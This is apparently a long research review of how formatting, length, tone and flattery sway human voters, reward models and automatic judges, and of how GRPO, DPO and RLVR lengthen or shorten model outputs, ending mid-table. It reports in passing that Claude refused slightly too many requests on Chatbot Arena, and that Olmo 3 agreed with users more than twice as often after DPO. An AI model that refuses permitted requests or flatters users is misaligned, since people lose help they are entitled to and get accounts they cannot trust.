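For Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, Lambert read some of GPT-4o-mini's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He noticed GPT-4o-mini's lists and line breaks, and also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short and plain, so the regression may count some votes against refusals as votes against short answers, and wrongly give Claude credit for those votes.

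The 2025 update added emojis and tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. After the researchers controlled for the other features, tone had much less weight than length, and emojis had almost none. The adjustment lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

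The site, now called Arena, has kept adjusting its method. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 it returned its ranking of search tools to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added corrections for votes collected during ordinary chats, where users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been using. Other leaderboards have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's 2025 *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes one for length, Markdown and loading time.

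### A larger set of features in French

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the same method to about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena. They added measures of readability, sentence length and vocabulary, and counted only the text users could see when they voted.

Bold text predicted winning more reliably than other formatting. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only feature in the regression. This fell to 19% when the regression included other formatting, and to 11% when it also included length and language. Length raised the odds by 8%, and the effect of lists was too small to distinguish from zero.

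Varied vocabulary had the largest dependable association, with 17% higher odds. The researchers measured it as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, so that long answers wouldn't score lower because of their length. Varied vocabulary may partly reflect specialised terms rather than better writing.

Length had a much larger weight than bold text on Chatbot Arena, but a slightly smaller one on Compar:IA. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Zilinskas and colleagues used absolute differences between answers instead of relative ones. But answers had also become long by 2026, with a median of 691 tokens on Compar:IA. Among answers shorter than the median, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 45%, compared with 6% among longer ones. Extra length may stop helping once both answers are long.

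Bold text raised the odds of winning by 16% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3% when they voted after several. People may rely on visible organisation when they have little else to judge by. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who voted later may have had different questions or habits.

### Changing one feature at a time

None of these regressions can hold content fixed. An answer with more bold text may also be more accurate, and counts of formatting don't measure accuracy. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) therefore took answers that contained a feature, such as bold text, and removed only that feature. They gave automatic judges and reward models 200 pairs of original and edited answers for each feature. The table shows how often four of these judges and models preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie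 as half a win, so a judge with no preference would score 50%.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured all five features. The three reward models favoured bold text but differed on the rest, so their preferences depend on their training data rather than on anything inherent in scoring answers. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, had almost no preference about lists. Other researchers had trained FsfairX further to remove known biases, but not biases about format, and the resulting model, OffsetBias, favoured lists more strongly than FsfairX did.

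Zhang and colleagues used existing data to compare people's preferences with GPT-4's. Winning answers averaged 20% more words than losing ones in people's votes on Chatbot Arena, and 36% more in GPT-4's judgements on AlpacaEval. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. The two sets of judgements covered different prompts and models, which could account for part of the gap.

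The researchers also tested how many biased comparisons it takes to change a reward model. They first removed every answer containing the feature from the preference data, then added pairs in which the chosen answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
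| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had about 72,000 pairs before the researchers removed any answers, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.7% about 500. So few examples may be enough because the two answers in each pair differ in only one way, which makes it unusually clear what is being rewarded. In ordinary preference data, the answers differ in dozens of ways, any of which could explain the choice. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can learn a bias from very few clean examples, but it doesn't measure how much bias a typical dataset contains.

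The biased reward models then affected the chat models trained with them. Llama 3 8B already used bold text and lists often, and DPO made both more common, even when the reward model was trained on the data without the added pairs. PPO increased both more than ordinary DPO did, as did a form of DPO in which the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to label.

Removing every answer with bold text or a list was a poor remedy, because it discarded 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. A reward model with a separate output for formatting, based on ODIN, worked better, reducing the preference for bold text from 89% to about 55% with little change in accuracy.

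### People and models judging the same pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues gave people and models the same pairs of answers, which differed in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers used the majority choice. They compared these choices with those of four reward models and three automatic judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

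People and models agreed most about structure. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models differed from the majority of people in only about 15% of pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models to favour lists less, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The preference for lists is therefore not unique to the models, at least for the short factual questions in this test.

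People and models differed much more about the other features:

- On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs, so tossing a coin would have matched people's choices about as well.
- The automatic judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.
- The models preferred the wordier version in 60% of pairs, and length was one of the two features on which the automatic judges differed most from people.

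Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at 0.36 with one strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions.

The paper tested length by padding answers, which can also change their style. In its example, the longer answer replaces "improves cardiovascular health" with a phrase about "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality", so a reader might reject it for its jargon rather than its length. Padding adds no information, so the result doesn't conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that judges favour longer answers mainly because they contain more information.

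The reward models may have learned some of these preferences from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time, a rate similar to that among AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, but the reward models still favoured jargon much more than people did. Here too, training seems to have turned a weak pattern in the data into a strong preference.

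Newer studies also find that some automatic judges exaggerate people's preferences. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11 percentage points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B favoured them 10 points more, but Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them about two points less. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that an automatic judge preferred a story by a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred the reasoning model's story 55% of the time. The judge also gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, so the surface features that judges reward don't always add text.

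### Confident and familiar answers

People also reward features that are harder to see than a list, such as an assertive tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive and complex a model's answers were, then asked people to mark errors and rate the answers. People preferred assertive answers, and assertiveness also affected how they marked errors, so asking raters to check for mistakes doesn't fully protect against the influence of a confident tone. Their overall ratings gave too little weight to whether an answer was factual and consistent. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, which fits OpenAI's earlier worry about WebGPT's authoritative tone.

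In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A 2024 experiment summarised in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that rich formatting and fake references influenced both people and automatic judges, even though fake references make an answer worse.

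People may also favour text because it sounds familiar. Another group led by a researcher named Zhang called this typicality bias in its 2025 work on "verbalized sampling". According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the main evidence is that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model (one with only pretraining) assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

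This matters because preference training would then reinforce whatever the model already tends to write. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality $q(y)$ plus a small bonus for familiarity, $\kappa \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, with the reference model's probability as the measure of what is familiar. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal model gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\kappa/\beta}\; e^{\,q(y)/\beta}.$$

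If $\kappa$ is 0.1 and β is 0.04, the exponent on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 3.5. If the reference model uses two equally good phrasings 60% and 40% of the time, raters with this bias would choose the more common one only 51% of the time, but the optimal model would use it 81% of the time. A reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would still have this effect, because the preferences themselves are biased.

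The group proposes a remedy that changes the prompt rather than the training. A user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

In the French votes, answers with more varied vocabulary tended to win, which seems to conflict with typicality bias. Both could be true, since an answer can use many different words in a conventional way. But the French study didn't measure how predictable the answers were, so it can't show whether voters also preferred more typical text.

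### Whether the preference is legitimate

In his textbook, Lambert defends style as something people value. He notes that a book can become a bestseller by retelling known material in a new way, and argues that presentation is part of what information communicates. On this view, someone who prefers an organised answer is choosing the one that is easier to use, and a model that learns to write such answers has improved.

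Research on teaching materials gives this view some support. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies, with about 12,000 participants, on the effect of headings, emphasis and similar cues. On average, these cues helped people remember and apply what they had read, and reduced the mental effort they reported. The participants were learning from one text, though, rather than choosing between two.

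Style doesn't seem to have hidden the models' true abilities in the French rankings either. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, compared with 0.72 for the original ranking. If style were only a distraction, the adjustment should have raised the correlation. The difference could be due to chance, and only 38 models had scores on both. Better models may organise their answers more, in which case style control removes some of what makes them better.

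The opposing argument is that a rater's choice is a poor guide to what helps a user. A rater may spend only a few minutes on somebody else's question and doesn't have to act on the answer, as a user does. A long, confident answer with headings looks complete even when it isn't, and checking each claim takes much longer than noticing the headings. The experiments on assertiveness and fake references show that people do mistake appearance for quality.

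Some evidence also suggests that reward models' preference for length is partly an error. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimated the average score for each answer length and subtracted it from the score of every answer of that length, without retraining the models. Across 33 reward models, accuracy at picking the better of two answers rose by 3.1 percentage points on average, although it fell by up to one point for some models. If the preference for length had been correct, removing it should have made the models less accurate. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that automatic judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, which raises a similar doubt about those judges.

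The two sides are partly arguing about different features. People still prefer lists when the content is almost the same, and there are good reasons a list might help. A preference for fake references or unjustified confidence is much harder to defend. Length falls in between, since extra text can be useful detail or padding.

LMSYS and Zilinskas et al. both call for experiments that randomly vary an answer's presentation, which would show whether formatting affects votes. To show whether formatting helps readers, researchers would also have to test what readers understood and whether they noticed mistakes.

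### Readers who prefer less

Preferences for fuller answers also depend on the question and the reader. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a test of excess length, cites earlier research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and more complex ones only when the event required it. Pooling easy and difficult questions can hide this, because the average may favour longer answers even if people want one-sentence answers to many of the questions.

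Studies of scientific writing suggest that readers can also prefer plainer text. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with technical backgrounds compared summaries with versions simplified by a language model, and favoured the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that readers tended to find scientific text clearer and more exciting after a language model had revised it, but still preferred many of the originals. Readers disagreed about which version seemed more trustworthy, and some named bullet lists as one sign that a model had helped write a text.

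Ratings also depend on what the reader already knows. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people new to a topic found plain-language summaries of research easier and more valuable, while people who already knew the topic rated all the versions about the same. An ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it gives an answer the same score for both groups unless the prompt mentions what the reader knows.

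## From 2025: when reinforcement learning on other rewards lengthens or shortens answers

When preference training changes a model's style, the cause could be what raters like or the algorithm that optimises for it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) helps to separate the two, because nobody judges how the answers read. If answers still get longer, raters' tastes can't be the reason. From 2025, researchers reported that models wrote more after RLVR in some cases and less in others, depending on the reward, the loss function and the starting model.

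### Reasoning and answers

Models trained this way often work through the problem first and then state an answer. Many chat products hide or collapse the reasoning, so users may read only the answer. A model can double the length of its reasoning without lengthening its answers, so total output length may be a poor measure of how much users see.

The best-known case of outputs getting longer is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT, and rewarded correct answers and the right format. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), average output length and test scores both rose as training went on. The model also began to reconsider its earlier steps, often with phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively".

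R1-Zero's outputs were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the developers addressed this in the next model, R1, by starting with SFT on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. After a round of reinforcement learning, they used more SFT, partly to improve the model's writing, and then a second round of reinforcement learning aimed at human preferences. The style of R1's answers therefore comes largely from kinds of training that R1-Zero didn't have.

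### How GRPO compares outputs

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO normally needs an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO, as Lambert explains, drops that network and compares several outputs for the same prompt with one another. The model writes a group of $G$ outputs, and output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then calculates how far each reward is above or below the group's average, a quantity called the advantage:

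$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose the model writes eight outputs for a maths problem and gets a reward of 1 for each correct one and 0 for each wrong one. If four are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct outputs have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If only two are correct, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

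As in PPO, training then makes the better outputs more likely and the worse ones less likely. Without the KL penalty and the limit on the size of each update, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{\ell_i}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell_i}\rho_{i,t}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of tokens in output $i$, including its reasoning, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of that output's token $t$ divided by its probability before the update. Dividing by $\ell_i$ averages over an output's tokens, so a long output has the same total weight as a short one.

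### Why a long wrong output costs less per token

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division can make outputs longer for reasons unrelated to better reasoning. The table shows the weight on each token when half of the answers in the group are correct, which makes the advantages 1 and −1.

| Output | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.01 | +0.001 |
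| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Training pushes down the probability of each token in a 1,000-token wrong output only a tenth as hard as in a 100-token one. It therefore discourages short mistakes more than long ones, and the model's wrong outputs tend to get longer. Among correct outputs, training favours short ones, because it pushes up the probability of each of their tokens harder.

Two later experiments fit this account. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO wrote longer outputs when it was wrong than when it was right. This isn't conclusive, since a model may both write more and fail more on hard problems. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compares two versions of a simpler training method. The version that learned from both correct and wrong outputs wrote longer outputs than the version that learned only from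 correct ones.

Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters in GRPO itself. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that high model accuracy leads to shorter outputs and low accuracy to longer ones, but that the influences of correct and wrong outputs roughly cancel out in GRPO, so the overall effect is small. That is plausible, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. The paper argues that the bias has a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that limits updates for whole outputs rather than single tokens.

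### The correction and its result

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum length allowed, instead of by each output's own length. Each token in a wrong output then receives the same penalty regardless of the output's length, so a wrong output of 1,000 tokens receives ten times the total penalty of one with 100. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

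They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on maths problems with each version of the algorithm. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. At first, outputs got longer and rewards rose with both versions. With ordinary GRPO, outputs kept getting longer even as rewards rose more slowly. With the correction, this continued growth stopped, and wrong outputs on five maths benchmarks were much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy.

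Popular PPO implementations have the same problem as GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations and found that all five did. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. RLHF experiments that used this software may therefore have had a length effect from the code as well as any from the reward model.

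### Whether longer reasoning finds more correct answers

The rival explanation for longer reasoning is that models solve more problems when they try several approaches and check their steps, so a reward for correct answers favours reasoning at greater length. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers took this view and wrote that more thinking time led to sophisticated behaviour.

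Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this account, since length still rose along with reward after they corrected the loss, and they don't claim that the correction explains all of the growth. But another of their experiments shows how easily the two causes can be confused. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra pretraining on mathematics. With ordinary GRPO, its accuracy and length rose together, as R1-Zero's had, which could suggest that it had learned to reason at length. With the corrected loss, accuracy still improved, but the outputs grew much less.

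They also tested whether reinforcement learning had created R1-Zero's tendency to reconsider its work in its outputs. The base model already wrote "wait" and "Aha!" in some of its outputs on 500 maths problems. R1-Zero did this more often, but its outputs with such phrases weren't necessarily more accurate.

*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero's results on questions about images. When training started from instruction-tuned models, outputs became much shorter early on and stayed short, though accuracy improved. Adding a reward for longer outputs lengthened them substantially but hardly changed accuracy. Rewarding length didn't produce better reasoning here, though longer reasoning may still help when a model learns to use it.

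Outputs can also get shorter because a model learns to finish its answer within the token limit. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports that the median output length of two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, fell while they trained on programming problems. Many early outputs contained long and sometimes repetitive reasoning, and some reached the token limit before giving an answer. Training penalised outputs without any code, which favoured outputs that finished within the limit, but the researchers didn't establish whether this caused the fall.

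### When supervised training has already made the model verbose

The same reward can lengthen or shorten outputs depending on the starting model. In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to two versions of Qwen3-4B, one with only pretraining and one that also had SFT on outputs from another small Qwen model. Both trained on science and maths questions, with a reward of 1 if a language model judged that the final answer matched the correct one. The researchers sorted the questions into five difficulty levels and trained on each level separately.

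| Starting model | Hardest questions | Easiest questions |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | fell from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000 | also fell |
| Pretraining only | began at about 1,200 and held steady or grew | fell from about 1,200 to below 500 |

The paper calls the outputs that fell from 4,200 tokens "high-scoring", but the scores rate the difficulty of the questions, not the quality of the outputs. SFT had taught the model to write at length, and reinforcement learning removed more than a quarter of that length on the hardest questions. Its outputs were still far longer than the pretrained model's had been at the start. Comparing only the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning would suggest that the method makes models concise, but the run from the pretrained model suggests otherwise.

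The split between easy and hard questions fits both explanations of length. A model answers easy questions correctly more often, which favours short outputs if the loss divides by length. But hard questions may simply need more reasoning. DeReason's figures cover the whole output, including the reasoning, so they don't show whether the final answers became shorter.

The shorter outputs don't seem to have reduced accuracy. Hu and colleagues' full recipe used SFT on the easier questions and reinforcement learning on the harder ones. The resulting model scored 50.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 46.8% for a model trained only with SFT.

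### Changing the reward

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes close to directly comparing rewards based on checking answers with scores from a reward model. The researchers trained a base model with each kind of reward on different sets of prompts, then measured the trained models' responses to AlpacaEval's everyday instructions.

| Reward | Training prompts | Mean tokens on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
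| None (base model) | – | 668 |
| Program or model that checks answers | Maths or web questions | 434–440 |
| Reward model | Maths | 400 |
| Reward model | Web questions | 528 |
| Reward model | Maths and chat | 665 |
| Reward model | Chat | 729 |

Training with rewards based on checking answers made chat responses about a third shorter. Training with the reward model on maths problems shortened them even more, and they became longer than the base model's only when the training prompts were all chat prompts. A reward model's bias towards longer responses may therefore have little effect on chat style unless training includes open-ended prompts, where a response can grow without becoming wrong. On maths problems, every version of the model averaged between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the base model's 466.

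The longer responses explained only part of the gain in quality. When the researchers applied style control like Chatbot Arena's to another benchmark, the win rates of the models trained on open-ended prompts fell by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points, but the order of the models stayed the same.

Rewards without human preferences can also shorten reasoning drastically. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after its own reasoning. When the reward was the logarithm of that probability, the reasoning became shorter at first. Its length recovered on problems with checkable answers, but on other questions it shrank to about 10 tokens and stayed there. Before training, longer reasoning had tended to go with a lower log-probability for the correct answer, so shorter reasoning initially tended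 to earn a higher reward. The researchers found no such correlation when they used the probability itself.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports changes in both directions on questions about sound. With plain GRPO and a reward for the outcome, the average output shrank almost to nothing. When the researchers also rewarded the reasoning for meeting a set of written criteria, outputs kept getting longer until a length penalty stabilised them. The collapse under plain GRPO shows that dividing by length doesn't always make outputs grow.

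### Rewards for the text that people read

Length was mostly a side effect in those experiments, but Kuaishou GameMind Lab chose it as a target for its models that play characters in games, described in the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026). The lab first used SFT on simulated conversations, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters and a Qwen model played the users. The resulting model sometimes wrote turns that were too long for casual conversation, more often as the conversation went on. It also made formatting mistakes and repeated itself.

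The developers then used GRPO with three rules. A character's turn had to follow the format, contain between 1 and 100 characters of text, not counting descriptions of actions, and avoid sentences too similar to earlier ones. A turn earned a reward of 1 if it met all three rules and 0 otherwise, so good formatting couldn't make up for excessive length.

After reinforcement learning, the share of the 8-billion-parameter model's turns within an acceptable length range rose from 82% to 98.5% on a general role-playing test, and from 77% to 100% on a test with characters from the target game, compared with SFT alone. These figures don't give the average length, and a turn could also fall outside the range by being too short, but the developers had complained about long turns. The model stayed in character about as well as before. Including a length limit in the prompt may have controlled length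 nearly as well, since the original Qwen model kept 98% of its turns within the range on the general test when given one.

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, measured style more fully. They tested three ways of using GRPO to make Qwen3-8B's responses more varied and original. They then counted features of its responses to 100 open-ended prompts, excluding the model's reasoning, so the figures describe only the answers a user would read.

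| Feature | Original model | DGRPO | DARLING | Trained primer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per answer | 261 | 23 | 410 | 141 |
| Mean words per sentence | 12.9 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 20.9 |
| Answers with a heading | 25% | 0.1% | 46% | 0.4% |
| Answers with bold text | 81% | 0.5% | 88% | 40% |
| Answers with a list | 43% | 0.5% | 86% | 8% |

DGRPO reduced every feature in the table. The trained model's answers were less than a tenth as long as the original model's and had almost no formatting. When asked to name a fighter from the UFC, a mixed martial arts competition, the trained model gave only a name and a nickname.

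DARLING made answers 57% longer and doubled the share that contained lists. For the same question, the model trained with DARLING wrote several paragraphs about a fighter, with bold text and a bulleted list. Both methods started from the same model and rewarded a combination of quality, variety and difference from the original model's answers. Neither reward included a term for length or layout.

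How each method used quality scores may explain part of the contrast. Both took the scores from a reward model, so human preferences still had some influence. DGRPO passed the score through a logistic function that levels off once an answer is reasonably good, while DARLING used the score directly. All else equal, raising a score from 2 to 10 increases DGRPO's reward by less than 0.1% but makes DARLING's five times as large. If the reward model gave higher scores to longer, more organised answers, DARLING would have kept rewarding them, while DGRPO would have added little reward once answers were reasonably good.

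Albalak and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the methods differed in other ways. DGRPO measured variety by the distance between numerical representations of the answers, while DARLING used a classifier that grouped answers with similar meanings. DARLING also made ten passes through the training data, and DGRPO made two.

The changes in the last column come from different prompts, not from reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the answers. Albalak and colleagues trained a separate model to write a short piece of guidance, or primer, for each prompt, and left the answering model unchanged. Its answers became 46% shorter, and far fewer contained lists.

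## 2025–2026: comparing the training stages of open models

Researchers ran most of the experiments above on small models that they had trained for the purpose. But some developers publish a checkpoint from each stage of a working chat model's training, so anyone can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see at which stage the style changed. The checkpoints share their architecture and pretraining, and each has had one more stage of training than the one before it.

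*Represented but misread* (2026) uses three such series. OLMo 2 and the Instruct version of Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI, go through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, as Tülu 3 did. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model, has a round of reinforcement learning between SFT and DPO. Because the order differs, a change that follows DPO in every series is more likely to be due to DPO itself. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses a longer list that also includes Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Zephyr.

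Many companies publish only a base model and a finished "instruct" model, so researchers often compare those two. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the instruct model has also had supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The two models also need different prompts. A base model continues text and often doesn't answer a bare question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes the common solution of showing the base model three example answers first. But if those answers contain lists and bold text, the model may copy the layout. The researchers therefore tested the base models behind Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B twice, once with formatted examples and once with the same examples stripped of formatting.

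A recent base model may also have picked up some chat style already, because the web has contained chatbots' answers since late 2022 and developers sometimes add similar text on purpose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes including instructions and step-by-step reasoning late in the base model's training to prepare it for the stages that follow.

### Length bias in Olmo 3's preference data

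Olmo 3 has 7 or 32 billion parameters and comes in several versions, including Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Lambert describes the Instruct models as "short, snappy" in *Olmo 3*, his announcement on Interconnects. The developers trained these models with SFT on about 2.2 million prompts, DPO on 260,000 preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning.

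Most of the pairs came from two sources, which supplied 125,000 each, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). For one set, GPT-4.1 rated four models' answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. In the other set, which had no rater, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model usually writes better answers. This second method is called delta learning because the model learns from the difference, or delta, between the two answers.

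Both sets strongly favoured longer answers. The chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs. In the Anthropic comparisons that Park and colleagues used, the average gap was under four tokens. GPT-4.1, the judge in the first set, tended to rate longer answers higher, and in the delta-learning set Qwen3 32B wrote longer answers than Qwen3 0.6B.

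The delta-learning pairs show that preference data can be biased towards length even if no person or judge is. Ettinger and colleagues write that models often learn this bias along with the difference in quality and then give significantly longer answers. Length-normalised DPO, which the developers also used for Tülu 3, doesn't prevent this because dividing by length can't remove a difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

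The developers therefore filtered the pairs from ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, keeping only those whose two answers differed by no more than 100 tokens. They left other subjects, such as maths and code, unfiltered because longer answers help on reasoning tasks. To choose the limit, they trained models with several limits, weighed benchmark scores against length, and tried the models out in what they call a "vibe test".

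### The effect of shorter answers on later training

The filter made answers substantially shorter, although the report gives no average lengths. It also lowered scores after DPO on tests where longer working helps, especially the maths benchmarks AIME and MATH. But the developers accepted the lower scores because they almost always preferred the more concise model in the vibe tests.

They then applied reinforcement learning to two DPO models, a concise one and one with higher scores. The concise model ended up better, and its scores on most benchmarks rose more steadily. The other model's training showed signs of instability earlier.

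Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the limit on response length explains this for the 7-billion-parameter model. During reinforcement learning, responses could have at most about 8,000 tokens, so a model that used fewer tokens for each step could fit in more reasoning. Another of their results is slight evidence against this, because benchmark scores hardly changed when they tried limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The higher limit should have helped if space had been the main constraint.

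In this case, removing some of the length bias did not permanently reduce the model's ability. A developer who compared only the benchmark scores of the two DPO checkpoints would have picked the wordier one.

### Scores after each stage

The table shows the Instruct models' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and their scores on AIME 2024, a set of difficult maths problems.

| Test and model size | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
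|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| AIME 2024, 32B | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| AIME 2024, 7B | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |

Olmo's AlpacaEval score, like Tülu 3's, rose most during DPO. During RLVR, Tülu 3's score stayed level, but the larger Olmo model's fell by about ten points while its maths score nearly doubled. The two families' scores aren't directly comparable, because Olmo's developers used GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo.

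An experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Think model suggests one reason for the fall. When the developers used reinforcement learning only on instructions that a program could check, such as a required number of words, the model got better at following them but its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on a mixture of tasks avoided this. For the chat prompts in the mixture, a language model scored each answer against a reference answer. Olmo's final training stage therefore isn't purely RLVR, and the judging model's preferences can still influence it.

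These scores are only indirect evidence about style. The correction removes the estimated effect of length but not of lists or bold text, so a drop of ten points could come from plainer formatting or worse answers. Olmo's developers write that they don't love the style of the models that score highest on the benchmark, but that a smaller lab gains a lot from the attention a high score brings.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how often the model goes along with a user. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Like answer length, the rate rose even with training on only the delta-learning pairs, whose answers nobody had rated. It was higher than with training on only the GPT-judged pairs.

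### SFT and DPO on the same answers

Ettinger and colleagues used an early version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model to partly separate the effect of the loss function from that of the data. They made preference pairs by delta learning, with the Qwen models' reasoning switched on. They then trained one copy of the model with more SFT on only the chosen answers and another with DPO on the full pairs.

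| Model | Average score on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
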